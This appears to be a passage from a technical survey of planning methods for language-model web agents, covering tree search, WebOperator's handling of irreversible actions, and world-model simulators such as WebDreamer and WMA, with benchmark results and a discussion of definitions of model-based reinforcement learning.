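| ReAct, one attempt | 53.8 | 28% |
| ReAct, best of 30 attempts | 59.1 | 32% |
| Reflexion, 30 attempts | 64.2 | 35% |
| LATS, 30 attempts | 75.9 | 38% |
| A fine-tuned model | 67.5 | 45% |
| Human expert | 82.1 | 59.6% |

LATS raised the score much more than the success rate. Its purchases were closer to what the user wanted, but most still missed at least one requirement. It completed only three more of the 50 requests than the best of 30 ReAct attempts. The fine-tuned model fully met more requests than LATS, although its average score was lower. Zhou and colleagues found that the reflections were often too generic to help in this environment, so they credit the improvement to better exploration.

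All the methods with 30 attempts depend on oracle feedback, which is information about the correct answer that the agent wouldn't have in normal use. In WebShop, clicking "Buy Now" ends the attempt and triggers the reward, so LATS can buy up to 30 items for one request and learn after each purchase how well the item matched. In a real shop, the agent would also have to return the items it didn't want.

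### Backtracking on full websites

WebShop is a simplified store with only a few kinds of page. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applies search with real interaction to the more realistic websites in WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks built on private, working copies of shops, forums and similar sites.

The program uses best-first search, which always continues from the most promising state found so far, wherever it is in the tree. To score a page, the program asks GPT-4o whether the agent has finished the task, is on the way to finishing it, or has failed. It counts these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and averages 20 of them. For example, 4 answers of success, 10 of progress and 6 of failure give the page a score of 0.45.

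The model proposes actions for that page. The scaffold samples 20 replies, keeps the five most common actions and executes each one. It adds the resulting pages to the queue with their parent's score, because scoring them all immediately would require more backtracking. The search stops when a page scores high enough or the scaffold has examined 20 states. The agent then goes to the best state found.

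In one task, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without tree search, it added the first, returned to the homepage and did not find the second. With tree search, it tried several continuations, abandoned the bad ones and eventually found the second item through the website's search box.

To abandon a path, the program resets the whole site and repeats the actions that led to the page where the search resumes. The browser's Back button isn't reliable, since it can lose the scroll position or text that the agent has typed. It presumably wouldn't remove an item from the comparison list either. Resetting and repeating is slow, because trying five actions from a page four steps deep can take 25 actions, of which only five are new.

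The search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, gained even more on VisualWebArena, rising from 7.6% to 16.7%. These runs allowed the agent only five actions per task. With 30 actions but no search, the GPT-4o agent reached only 19.8% on VisualWebArena, so letting it act for longer helped less than letting it try alternatives.

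Koh and colleagues also compared their tree search with simple re-ranking on 200 tasks. In re-ranking, the agent completed several separate attempts and the same evaluator chose the best. The agent succeeded on 24.5% of tasks with neither method. Re-ranking levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts, while tree search reached 32% with a budget of five states and 37% with a budget of 20. Returning to a promising page halfway through an attempt seems to help more than starting again from the beginning.

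The full search can use up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without it, and methods that need less compute soon scored higher. Koh and colleagues' comparison includes AgentOccam, which changes how the agent receives web pages and scored 43.1% on WebArena without their tree search. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) reports that an agent that reuses past experience scored higher than the tree search on VisualWebArena, also with GPT-4o, while using at most a third of the tokens. These comparisons involve different agents, so adding search might still improve the better ones.

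### When the agent can't go back

Resetting works in WebArena because the researchers own the websites. On a live site, the agent can't restore the database, and repeating its earlier actions may cause further changes. If the path to a page includes posting a comment, the agent posts it again every time it returns to that page. Koh and colleagues conclude that any real deployment would have to exclude irreversible actions, such as placing an order, from the search.

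Excluding them entirely would make many tasks impossible, such as buying something, which requires placing an order. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the search include these actions but treats them differently. It divides a website's state into a temporary part, such as the scroll position or an open menu, and a persistent part, such as data on the server. It classes actions that change the persistent part as destructive and those that change only the temporary part as safe.

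WebOperator checks for destructive actions twice. Before a click, a simple rule treats most buttons as potentially destructive and most links as safe. After the click, the program looks at the requests the browser sent. Requests that only fetch data suggest a safe action, while requests that submit or delete data suggest a destructive one. If the action was destructive, the program discards every earlier state and starts a new tree from the current page.

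The first check is cautious, and only about 37% of the actions it flagged turned out to be destructive. The second is better informed but comes too late to prevent a destructive action. It stops the program from relying on states that no longer exist, but it can't cancel an order that has already been placed.

Going back to a safe page also needs care, because live pages change between visits. WebOperator first retraces the path in a separate browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. If any page doesn't match, it stops going back and leaves the main tab unchanged. On a site that changes constantly, going back may fail every time, and the search then becomes a sequence of actions with no branches.

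Dihan and colleagues measured the effect of each part of WebOperator on 155 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o. An agent that considered several actions at each step, without a tree, completed 85 tasks. Adding a basic tree search reduced this to 80. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the result provides no evidence that unreliable backtracking helps. Handling destructive actions and returning to earlier pages faster left the total at 80. New rules for choosing the next action, which favour reversible actions early and postpone destructive ones, raised it to 91, and the check in a separate tab raised it to 93, or 60%. On the full benchmark, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the tasks, nearly three times the share that Koh and colleagues had reported with the same family of model.

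The problem largely disappears in tasks that only involve reading. *TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web and keeps a separate branch of notes for each line of enquiry. When a branch stops producing useful evidence, the agent returns to an earlier point in its notes and tries another query. The web pages are real, but reading them rarely changes anything, so the agent has nothing to reset. Removing the ability to branch and return lowered the agent's score on one benchmark from 56.3 to 48.0.

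For tasks that do change things, Koh and colleagues suggest training a world model, so that the search could simulate an order before the agent places it. Based on their false alarms, Dihan and colleagues similarly expect that a more precise warning before a click would need a method that takes more computation, such as a learned model that predicts the action's effects.

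## How do web agents predict a page before they click?

An agent often can't undo a click on a live website, but it can simulate the click without changing the site. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of world models, gives the example of an agent about to click "Purchase". The agent can first have a model describe the page that would follow, and revise its plan if the predicted page shows an error or an unintended charge.

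Gu and colleagues built their agent, WebDreamer, on the assumption that a general language model knows enough about websites to make useful predictions without further training.

### How WebDreamer chooses an action

The first section followed WebDreamer as it chose between clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. The full procedure has a few more steps, which the scaffold repeats on every page:

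1. *Propose.* The model suggests several actions.
2. *Filter.* The scaffold shows the model this list, asks which actions could possibly help with the task, and drops the others.
3. *Simulate.* For each remaining action, the model describes in words what would change on the page, such as elements that appear or disappear and text that changes.
4. *Score.* The model judges each predicted result against the user's task. A result that completes the task scores 1.0, a result that is on the right track scores 0.5, and anything else scores 0.
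5. *Act.* The scaffold averages the scores for each action and carries out the action with the highest average, here "Electronics" with 0.8.
6. *Observe.* The browser loads the real page, and the scaffold starts again from there.

The loop ends when the agent issues a stop action, reaches its step limit, or repeats an action more than three times.

The scaffold simulates each action more than once, scores each simulation more than once, and averages the scores. Averaging helps separate actions that would otherwise tie, since most sensible clicks early in a task are "on the right track".

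The agent filters the sampled actions because the number of sensible actions varies from page to page, while the scaffold always samples the same number. Under the filter's prompt, the model should keep any action that might help later, even indirectly, and must keep at least one. When Gu and colleagues removed the filter in a test on shopping tasks, the success rate fell. They explain that simulating irrelevant actions adds noise, which makes sense, because the agent can choose a poor action if the model happens to predict a good result for it.

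### Replanning after every click

Engineers call this kind of loop *model predictive control*. The controller simulates possible sequences of actions up to a planning horizon of H steps, scores the outcomes and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the new situation and plans again. Reasoning via Planning, by contrast, searches once and returns a complete plan.

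Replanning limits the damage from a wrong prediction. If the model predicts that the "Electronics" page will have a link to storage devices, but the real page has only a search box, a plan made in advance would fail at its second step. WebDreamer discards the predicted page as soon as the real one loads, and its next set of candidate actions can include using the search box. However, the agent can correct a wrong prediction only after acting on it. If the model predicts that a button will only open a summary of the order, but the button places the order, the agent learns of the mistake from the confirmation page.

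In the published example, the model looks two steps ahead. It predicts the page behind "Electronics", then proposes another action on that imagined page and predicts its effect. The main experiments use a horizon of one, because Gu and colleagues found that longer simulations worked less well. In those experiments, WebDreamer compares only single actions, each simulated from a real page.

### Results on test sites and live sites

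Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on three benchmarks. From VisualWebArena, they used the 233 human-verified tasks, which cover a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The other two, Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live, use real public websites. To save money, the team sampled 100 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, which are graded by an automatic grader that agrees with human graders 85% of the time. Mind2Web-Live has 104 tasks on 69 sites, and an agent succeeds only if it completes every intermediate step marked as essential in the benchmark.

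| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, simulator GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, simulator Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, simulator Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| WebDreamer, simulator Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Search with real interaction | 26.2% | – | – |

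With GPT-4o as the simulator, WebDreamer completed about 14 more tasks than the reactive agent on VisualWebArena, 11 more on Online-Mind2Web and five more on Mind2Web-Live. The difference on Mind2Web-Live, five tasks out of 104, could easily be chance. A second table in the paper gives 23.2% for WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, which is one task fewer. Some of the gain comes from comparing several candidate actions, since a version that scored the actions without simulating them also beat the reactive agent on the shopping tasks, though by much less.

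Gu and colleagues reran Koh and colleagues' search with real interaction, described in the previous section, on these 233 tasks. The search completed about six more tasks than WebDreamer. It has no results on the two live benchmarks, where nobody can reset the sites.

WebDreamer's advantage over the tree search is speed. The next table gives the average real actions and time per task on VisualWebArena. All three agents use GPT-4o.

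| Site | Reactive agent | Search with real interaction | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 3.4 steps, 68 s | 9.9 steps, 749 s | 4.1 steps, 184 s |
| Forum | 5.1 steps, 84 s | 13.6 steps, 972 s | 5.2 steps, 234 s |
| Shop | 4.5 steps, 88 s | 11.4 steps, 786 s | 4.5 steps, 179 s |

WebDreamer takes about as many real steps as the reactive agent because it tries alternatives only in simulation. It finishes a task in roughly a quarter of the time the tree search needs, but it is slower than the reactive agent, taking 40 to 45 seconds per action instead of 16 to 20. A task of about five clicks would take three or four minutes.

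### Dreamer-7B, a simulator trained on random clicks

Much of that time and cost comes from querying a large general model for every prediction. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Dreamer-7B, to do only the simulation step.

To build the training data, a program opened pages listed in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and performed random actions on them. It favoured clicks, because people click more than they do anything else, and elements that had just appeared, such as a button in a menu that the previous action had opened. A language model supplied plausible queries for search boxes. The program took a screenshot before and after each action and drew a red box around the element involved. A larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, then compared the screenshots and described what had changed.

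After filtering out failed and potentially harmful interactions, the team had about 3.16 million examples from 1.25 million web addresses. Each contains the first screenshot, the action and a written description of the change. The examples are synthetic in that no person chose the actions or wrote the descriptions, but the changes happened on real pages. Clicks make up 84% of the actions. Random clicking seldom gets through a checkout form, so the data presumably contains few completed purchases, which are among the actions where predicting the result beforehand matters most.

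Training improved the simulator. Dreamer-7B started from Qwen2-VL-7B, which as a simulator gave no improvement over the reactive agent on two of the three benchmarks. After training, it raised the success rate by four to five percentage points on each benchmark and came within two points of GPT-4o. It also did better than Qwen2-VL-72B, a model ten times its size that had written the descriptions it learned from but had not had this training itself. The larger model was given both screenshots when it wrote those descriptions, and describing the second screenshot is much easier than predicting it from the first.

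The two simulators also differ in how much detail they predict. For a click on a "Dosage" link, GPT-4o correctly predicted the information that would appear, but added guesses about the page's address and layout. Dreamer-7B predicted only the main content. Gu and colleagues consider the extra details a possible source of noise for the components that use the predictions.

Training Dreamer-7B on another 25,000 examples from each of the three VisualWebArena sites produced three specialised simulators. The overall success rate rose from 21.9% to 23.2%, the same as GPT-4o's, although the paper describes the specialised models as surpassing GPT-4o. Compared with GPT-4o, the specialised simulators completed one more task on the classifieds site, did worse on the forum and tied on the shopping site. Forum pages are dense with text, and the extra training made no difference there.

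### Predicting only what changes

A simulator that wrote out the whole next page would mostly copy the current one. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) built the world-model-augmented (WMA) web agent around this observation, at about the same time as WebDreamer. In a preliminary test, general models were poor at identifying the page that an action leads to. GPT-4o also chose the right action out of ten 73% of the time when it could see the real result of each, but only 53% of the time when it could not. This suggested that a trained simulator could help by predicting those results.

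The agents read a page as an accessibility tree, a simplified text version of its elements, which averages about 4,000 tokens. To build a shorter training target, a program pairs each element of the old page with its closest match on the new page, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method. It then lists which elements the action updated, deleted or added. Adding a product to the basket might produce one updated element (the item count) and one added element (a confirmation message). A language model turns this list into a short description, which the simulator learns to predict.

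The simulator is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. It was trained on about 14,000 transitions that GPT-4o-mini produced while attempting 870 invented tasks on the WebArena sites. The agent chooses among simulated actions much as WebDreamer does. The evaluator is another small Llama model, trained to estimate how far along a task is. For example, the third step of a recorded six-step solution has a value of 0.5.

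The WMA simulator receives the user's instruction along with the page and the action, whereas WebDreamer's simulation prompt leaves out the instruction. Including it may help the simulator mention the parts of the page that matter for the task, but it could also bias the predictions toward what the user hopes to see. Chae and colleagues don't compare the two versions.

On the 812 WebArena tasks, the simulator raised the success rate from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o as the policy, and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. Chae and colleagues point out that their relative gain with GPT-4o is slightly larger than that of Koh and colleagues' tree search. It is larger because they started from a lower success rate; the tree search gained slightly more in percentage points. The WMA agent took 140 seconds per task, while the tree search took 748 and cost 6.8 times as much in model fees. Part of the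 cost difference arises because the WMA agent reads only text, while the tree search also processes images.

The benefit varied between sites. With GPT-4o-mini, success on map tasks almost doubled, from 11.6% to 22.3%, while success on shopping tasks barely rose, from 18.8% to 19.3%. Chae and colleagues suggest that a shop has too many possible pages to learn, because every search returns a different list of products.

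In an ablation on 200 WebArena tasks, they changed one component at a time:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full WMA agent | 22.0% |
| Evaluator sees the actions but no predictions | 18.0% |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini as simulator, without training | 17.5% |
| Simulator trained to write the whole next page | 14.5% |

The last row supports the decision to predict only changes, because the agent did worse with a simulator trained on full pages than with no simulator. The untrained simulator, GPT-4o-mini, didn't help either. GPT-4o did help without training in WebDreamer, but it is a much stronger model.

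The WebArena simulator had trained on the same sites used in the test. A second benchmark, Mind2Web, is a better test of how well the method transfers, because some of its tasks involve websites or subject areas absent from the training data. Chae and colleagues added their simulator to an existing agent that reuses routines from earlier tasks. The rate of fully completed tasks rose from 15.3% to 25.4% for new tasks on familiar sites, from 6.2% to 8.5% on unfamiliar sites, and from 9.5% to 10.1% in unfamiliar subject areas. The gain shrinks quickly as the sites become less familiar, although Chae and colleagues describe the results as strong generalisation.

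### A prediction that tells two actions apart

WebDreamer and the WMA agent both predict changes to the page. WebWorld, a simulator trained on more than a million real browsing sessions, instead predicts the full state in a structured format. Li and colleagues conclude that full states suit compact environments such as text games, while changes suit large, repetitive ones such as web pages. However, in comparisons that the survey cites, descriptions of changes were about as useful as full page code for short simulations but got worse fastest as simulations grew longer. This is plausible because a second prediction has to build on a page that exists only as an old screenshot plus a few sentences. DynaWeb, a system from 2026, avoids this by predicting the change and then applying it to the old page to produce a complete new one.

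A description can also be accurate without helping the agent choose. If the simulator predicts "a list of products will appear" for each of two links, both predictions may be true, but they give the evaluator no basis for preferring one link. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) proposes training simulators to avoid this failure.

The training data consists of 7,730 points at which recorded sessions took different actions from the same page, so the real result of each action is known. The simulator predicts the result of one action. A second model, the judge, receives this prediction and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed an alternative, but not the original page, the task or the action. The simulator earns a reward if the judge picks the right page, so it learns to describe whatever distinguishes the two results. Training doesn't prescribe a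 format or level of detail. In one example from a forum, this simulator identified the specific change that the action caused, while WebDreamer's description fitted a different action and WebWorld's long output mostly repeated the old page. The paper reports that its simulator also improved task success on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena.

*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) applies a similar idea to risky actions. Its benchmark, SafeWebWorld, measures whether a predicted page keeps the facts an agent needs to decide whether to go ahead, ask the user or stop.

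### Planning over summaries

*SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) simulates pages in even less detail. A language model first summarises the current page in ordinary language, and this summary is the state. The policy proposes possible next steps, the simulator predicts the next summary for each, and an evaluator compares the predictions with the goal. A separate component then turns the chosen step into a browser action, so the planner can consider a step such as "set the departure date" without working out which calendar cell to click.

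This arrangement helps with longer simulations. WebDreamer's simulator takes in a screenshot and returns text, so its input and output have different formats. In SimuRA both are summaries, so each prediction can serve directly as the starting point for the next. However, the simulator can't use any fact that the summary left out.

Deng and colleagues derive the design from a general rule for planning. For a plan that runs from step t to step T, the agent should choose the actions with the highest expected value of

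Σ γₖ · r(g, sₖ) + γ_T · V(s_T),

where the sum runs over the steps before T. Here r(g, sₖ) is the reward that state sₖ earns for the goal g, and the weights γ make later rewards count for less. V(s_T) estimates everything that will follow after the simulation stops. WebDreamer with a horizon of one keeps only the last term, since it judges a single predicted page by how promising it looks. The shorter the simulation, the more the choice depends on that estimate.

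To test SimuRA, Deng and colleagues created FlightQA, a set of flight searches on live websites. They argue that existing benchmarks mostly rely on simplified copies of sites, use outdated questions or lack a convincing way to measure success. SimuRA raised the success rate on flight search from 0% to 32.2%, but the 0% comes from a baseline agent with a different overall structure, so the gain reflects the whole architecture and not just the simulator. A more informative comparison replaces simulation with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The success rate with simulation was up to 124% higher in relative terms, or more than double. If that largest gain was on flight search, step-by-step reasoning would have succeeded about 14% of the time, and the simulator would account for somewhat more than half of the improvement over the baseline.

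### Sending a bad action back

All the agents described so far pick the best candidate, even when every candidate is bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with WAC, an agent that uses the same model as an adviser and as a simulator.

Before the policy proposes anything, a routing step decides whether the page is difficult enough to need advice. If it is, the scaffold prompts the adviser for suggestions and passes them to the policy. The advice contains no predicted outcome for the scaffold to compare, so this part isn't simulation as the first section defines it.

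The policy proposes candidate actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, and an evaluator gives each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written reason. If the best score reaches a threshold, the scaffold carries out that action. Otherwise it returns the low-scoring actions to the policy with the reasons, and the policy proposes new ones. The scaffold keeps the best earlier candidates in the pool and repeats the process up to a fixed number of rounds. If no action has reached the threshold by then, it carries out the highest-scoring one anyway.

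| Agent | What the simulator predicts | Source of the simulator | How the scaffold uses the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer | Changes to the page | Prompted GPT-4o, or Dreamer-7B | Picks the best action |
| WMA | Changes to the page | Small model trained on 14,000 transitions | Picks the best action |
| SimuRA | Summary of the next page | Prompted model | Picks the best step, then finds a browser action for it |
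| WAC | Description of the next page | Prompted model, the same as the policy | Picks the best action or asks for new ones |

Chae and colleagues had tried a simpler correction method on the map tasks in WebArena. Their policy proposed one action, received the predicted result and could then revise the action. This raised the success rate from 11.6% to only 13.4%, while choosing among several simulated actions gave a rate of 22.3%. WAC combines choice and correction, and its correction loop uses an explicit criticism instead of the prediction alone.

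Shen and colleagues measured what each part of WAC adds on the 56 classifieds tasks in VisualWebArena, using Qwen3-VL-Plus throughout. The reactive agent solved 30.4%, WebDreamer 32.1%, WebDreamer with the correction loop 33.9%, and the complete WAC agent 35.7%. Each increase is one more task solved, which is too small a difference to tell which part helps. WAC also scored 35.7% when the policy began with a single candidate. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that criticism can partly replace sampling many actions, which would reduce the number of queries.

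### Repeating the comparison with newer models

The comparison in Shen and colleagues' paper is also a check on WebDreamer, which they re-implemented with models released well after GPT-4o.

| Test and model | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | WAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, Qwen3-VL-Plus | 22.7% | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Qwen3-VL-Plus | 12.7% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| VisualWebArena classifieds, GLM-4.5v | 21.4% | 33.9% | 37.5% |
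| VisualWebArena forum, GLM-4.6v | 7.9% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

WebDreamer did no better than the reactive agent on the 233 VisualWebArena tasks, where Gu and colleagues had reported a gain of six percentage points. On live websites it gained two points, compared with 11 in the original experiment. WAC solved about four more VisualWebArena tasks than WebDreamer. With the GLM models, however, WebDreamer solved seven more of the 56 classifieds tasks than the reactive agent. The benefit of simulation therefore seems to depend heavily on the underlying model, but not in any simple way on how recent that model is.

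The two papers' results on live sites aren't directly comparable, because Gu and colleagues used a sample of 100 tasks, a different model and an earlier version of the sites. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable, because all the agents in a paper ran under the same conditions.

In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) adapted WebDreamer from websites to desktop software. They tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use ordinary desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard. All versions used the same model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 360 tasks, and the results are averages of three runs.

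| Agent | Up to 15 actions | Up to 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 42.5% | 44.9% |
| Three candidates, evaluator without simulation | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| WebDreamer, one step ahead | 41.4% | 47.0% |
| WebDreamer, two steps ahead | 40.1% | 47.5% |

With 50 actions, WebDreamer beat the reactive agent by about two points, but so did an evaluator that compared the same number of candidates without any predictions. With 15 actions, the simulation seems to have slightly hurt performance. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a text simulator that can consult tutorials. Without the tutorials, it gained at most two points over the evaluator alone, which is within the variation between runs.

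Two other changes made a larger difference. Giving the reactive agent a written tutorial for each task raised its success rate to 47.8% with 15 actions and 51.7% with 50. Once the agents had tutorials, even real screenshots of what would happen next added almost nothing. Replacing the model with the newer Qwen3.8-27B raised the reactive agent's success rate to 57.4% with 15 actions and 65.7% with 50, without a tutorial or a simulator. Both rates are well above anything the older model achieved with simulated pages.

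## Which of these agents count as model-based?

Researchers who study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, classify agents as model-based or model-free. Here, "model" means a model of the environment, so an agent can run entirely on a language model and still be model-free. "Model-based" has at least three definitions, and an agent can be model-based under one but not another.

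### Three definitions

The usual textbook definition of "model-based" is the broadest. A model is anything that lets an agent predict how the environment will respond to an action, and planning means choosing actions by considering future situations before they occur. A method is model-based if it plans with a model, and model-free if it learns by trial and error alone. The model can be a *sample model*, which returns one possible outcome at a time instead of listing every outcome with its probability. Sample models are often easier to build. For example, a few lines of code can simulate a roll of twelve dice, but working out the probability of every total takes more effort. A language model that describes the next web page is a sample model.

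*Part 2* of OpenAI's 2018 course Spinning Up classifies agents by whether the agent "has access to (or learns) a model of the environment", defined as "a function which predicts state transitions and rewards". A simulator that only describes the next page predicts the state transition but not the reward, which comes from the evaluator that scores the page. OpenAI applies the term "model-based" only to algorithms that use their model, which excludes agents that never request a prediction. If access alone were enough, almost any agent built on a language model would count, since the scaffold could always prompt the model for a prediction.

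*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model more narrowly, as "a form of reversible access to the MDP dynamics (known or learned)". An MDP, or Markov decision process, describes a decision problem by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Reversible access lets an agent return to a state and try a different action, as people do when they plan in their heads, instead of having to continue from wherever its last action led.

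Their definition also depends on what the method stores. A local solution covers only some states, such as those near the current one, and the program may discard it after use. A global solution is a policy or value function for every state. Combining the two criteria gives three categories:

| | Local solution only | Global solution |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a model | Planning | Model-based reinforcement learning |
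| Uses no model | – | Model-free reinforcement learning |

Moerland and colleagues chose the second criterion partly because of AlphaZero. AlphaZero searches using the rules of the game, which looks like planning, but it also learns a policy and a value function for all positions. Many researchers call it a reinforcement learning algorithm, so Moerland and colleagues decided that learning such a global solution is what makes a method reinforcement learning.

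Moerland and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about whether model predictive control, the replanning loop that WebDreamer uses, counts as model-based reinforcement learning. OpenAI includes it and calls it "pure planning". Moerland and colleagues exclude planning over a learned model if the agent learns no global solution. WebDreamer is therefore model-based under the textbook definition and OpenAI's test, but under Moerland and colleagues' narrow definition it only plans.

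### How the agents compare

All three definitions are older than these agents, so the verdicts below come from applying their wording to later designs. "Planning" in the fourth column means planning without reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Textbook definition | Access test | Narrow definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning via Planning | Yes | Yes | Planning | The language model predicts each next state, and the search compares the results |
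| WebDreamer | Yes | Yes | Planning | The language model predicts the page after each action, and the scores of these pages decide the click |
| Tree of Thoughts | Weakly | Weakly | Planning | Joining text usually gives the next state, so there is little to predict |
| Language Agent Tree Search, reasoning only | Weakly | Weakly | Planning | It treats states much as Tree of Thoughts does |
| Language Agent Tree Search, interactive | No | No | Planning, if a resettable environment counts as a model | It carries out each action instead of predicting the result |
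| Re-ranking | No | No | Neither | It scores candidate actions without predicted outcomes |
| Reactive agent | No | No | Neither | It picks an action from the current observation |

WebDreamer differs from re-ranking only in that it predicts the page each proposed action would lead to. If the scaffold skips this simulation step and scores the actions directly, WebDreamer is no longer model-based.

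Tree of Thoughts is harder to classify. If its environment is the growing text, then the rule that adds a new thought is a perfect model of that environment, just as the rules of chess are for AlphaZero. But every program that searches over text would count as model-based by that standard, including programs that never predict anything uncertain.

Researchers also disagree about Tree of Thoughts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, describe Reasoning via Planning as explicit world modelling and Tree of Thoughts as implicit. They argue that the language model in Tree of Thoughts has to infer how a step changes the partial solution, but doesn't write out the new state as a separate prediction. Hu and Shu discuss tree-structured search as one of the existing ways of reasoning with language models, which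 in their view lack an internal world model. It seems fair to call Tree of Thoughts weakly model-based, because the language model must implicitly predict where a step leads, but nobody can test that prediction apart from the search. With Reasoning via Planning, a researcher can compare each predicted state with the correct one.

Chae and colleagues' web agent comes closer to the narrow definition than any agent in the table. They trained its simulator on recorded page changes and its evaluator to estimate progress on any page, so the evaluator is in effect a learned value function. Moerland and colleagues require only that a method use learning to approximate a global value or policy function, so this agent arguably qualifies. However, its evaluator learned from recorded solutions, not from rewards for the agent's own actions.

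### Planning without reinforcement learning

Reasoning via Planning keeps the weights of its language model frozen. During the search, the program estimates the value of each move it tries, but it uses these estimates only for the current problem. If the same block puzzle came up again, it would have to repeat the search. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *decision-time planning* and don't usually regard it as learning, because the program keeps no long-term record of values or policies. A Dyna agent, by contrast, uses simulated transitions to update stored values, so it can do better the next time it enters the same maze.

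In expert iteration, a method OpenAI describes, a policy suggests actions, and a planning algorithm such as Monte Carlo tree search uses a model to find a better action than the policy would have chosen alone. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose that action itself. AlphaZero works this way, but Reasoning via Planning omits the training step. If its developers fine-tuned the language model on the plans the search found and then searched again with the improved model, the procedure would count as model-based reinforcement learning under all three definitions.

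Frozen weights alone don't determine whether an agent counts as model-based, since AlphaZero can also play a match without updating its weights. But its policy and value function were trained earlier on the same game, with search results as the targets.

Training also gives a language model a policy that can suggest an action for any arrangement of blocks. If this policy counted as a global solution, Reasoning via Planning would be model-based reinforcement learning. But a reactive agent with the same language model would then be model-free reinforcement learning, even if the language model had never received a reward for moving a block. It makes more sense to count only policies and value functions learned for the decision problem at hand.

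Some newer language models would meet even that stricter condition. RWML, a method from Li and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model first to predict next states and then to complete tasks. An agent whose scaffold used such a model as a simulator during search would satisfy all three definitions. If the scaffold used the model only to choose the next action, the agent would be reactive, even though the model had been trained to predict outcomes.

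Written notes are another borderline case, because they can change an agent's behaviour without changing any weights. In Language Agent Tree Search, the model's notes on a failed attempt help with later attempts at the same task, so they form part of a local solution. Li and colleagues describe Steve-Evolving, a Minecraft agent that keeps successful routines and rules for avoiding known mistakes, then adds them to its prompts in later tasks. This is learning in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether a collection of notes can count as a global solution, since it may contain nothing about most states.

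### Does Language Agent Tree Search use a world model?

Researchers disagree about whether Language Agent Tree Search is model-based. Zhou and colleagues, who created it, write that it needs no world model because it interacts with the environment. A later survey by Li and colleagues includes it twice in a 2026 chart of text world models, once with WebDreamer among models of digital environments such as websites, and once with Reasoning via Planning among models of abstract problems such as mathematics.

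The survey defines a text world model as one that predicts the result of an action. Its entry for digital environments is hard to reconcile with that definition, because the interactive version of Language Agent Tree Search observes the result instead of predicting it.

The survey's definition allows the next state to come from a program, which offers a possible defence. Li and colleagues count software sandboxes as world models, including 191 that the EnvScaler system produced. WebShop is also a program that imitates something real, so it could count as well. But then every agent tested in WebShop, even a reactive one, would be using a world model. The chart also lists Language Agent Tree Search under natural-language models, not under executable code with the EnvScaler sandboxes.

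The entry for abstract problems makes more sense if it refers to the reasoning-only version, but that version resembles Tree of Thoughts, which the chart leaves out.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "planning". Zhou and colleagues use it interchangeably with "search", so for them an agent can plan by trying actions in a real environment. Under the textbook definition, planning requires a model that can predict what would happen, so a reader who knows that definition could easily assume that an agent that plans must have a simulator.

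Reversible access describes the interactive version better, because WebShop lets the program return to an earlier page and try another product. If this counts as a model in the sense that Moerland and colleagues use, the agent is model-based even though it plans in the real environment, without a simulator. Whether the agent counts as model-based then depends on where it runs, because in a shop where orders are final, the same program would lose its reversible access after the first purchase.

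If an agent searched a private copy of a shop's website, found a good sequence of clicks, and then repeated it in the real shop, the copy would be a model under all three definitions because it would predict how the real shop behaves. In the published experiment, however, the agent had to succeed in WebShop itself, so WebShop wasn't used to predict any other shop. For the interactive version, Zhou and colleagues' description is therefore more accurate than the survey's chart.

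### A simulator the agent did not learn

One objection to calling Reasoning via Planning or WebDreamer model-based is that neither agent learned its simulator from its own experience. OpenAI notes that an agent usually has no exact model of its environment, and so must learn one "purely from experience". In the simplest case, which Moerland and colleagues describe, the agent counts what happened:

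T(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / Σ n(s, a, s′),

where n(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a in state s led to state s′, and the sum runs over all the next states observed. If an agent clicks a button ten times and reaches the basket eight times, the model gives the basket a probability of 0.8. If the next click fails, the probability falls to 8/11, or about 0.73. A frozen language model does not update its weights after a failed click.

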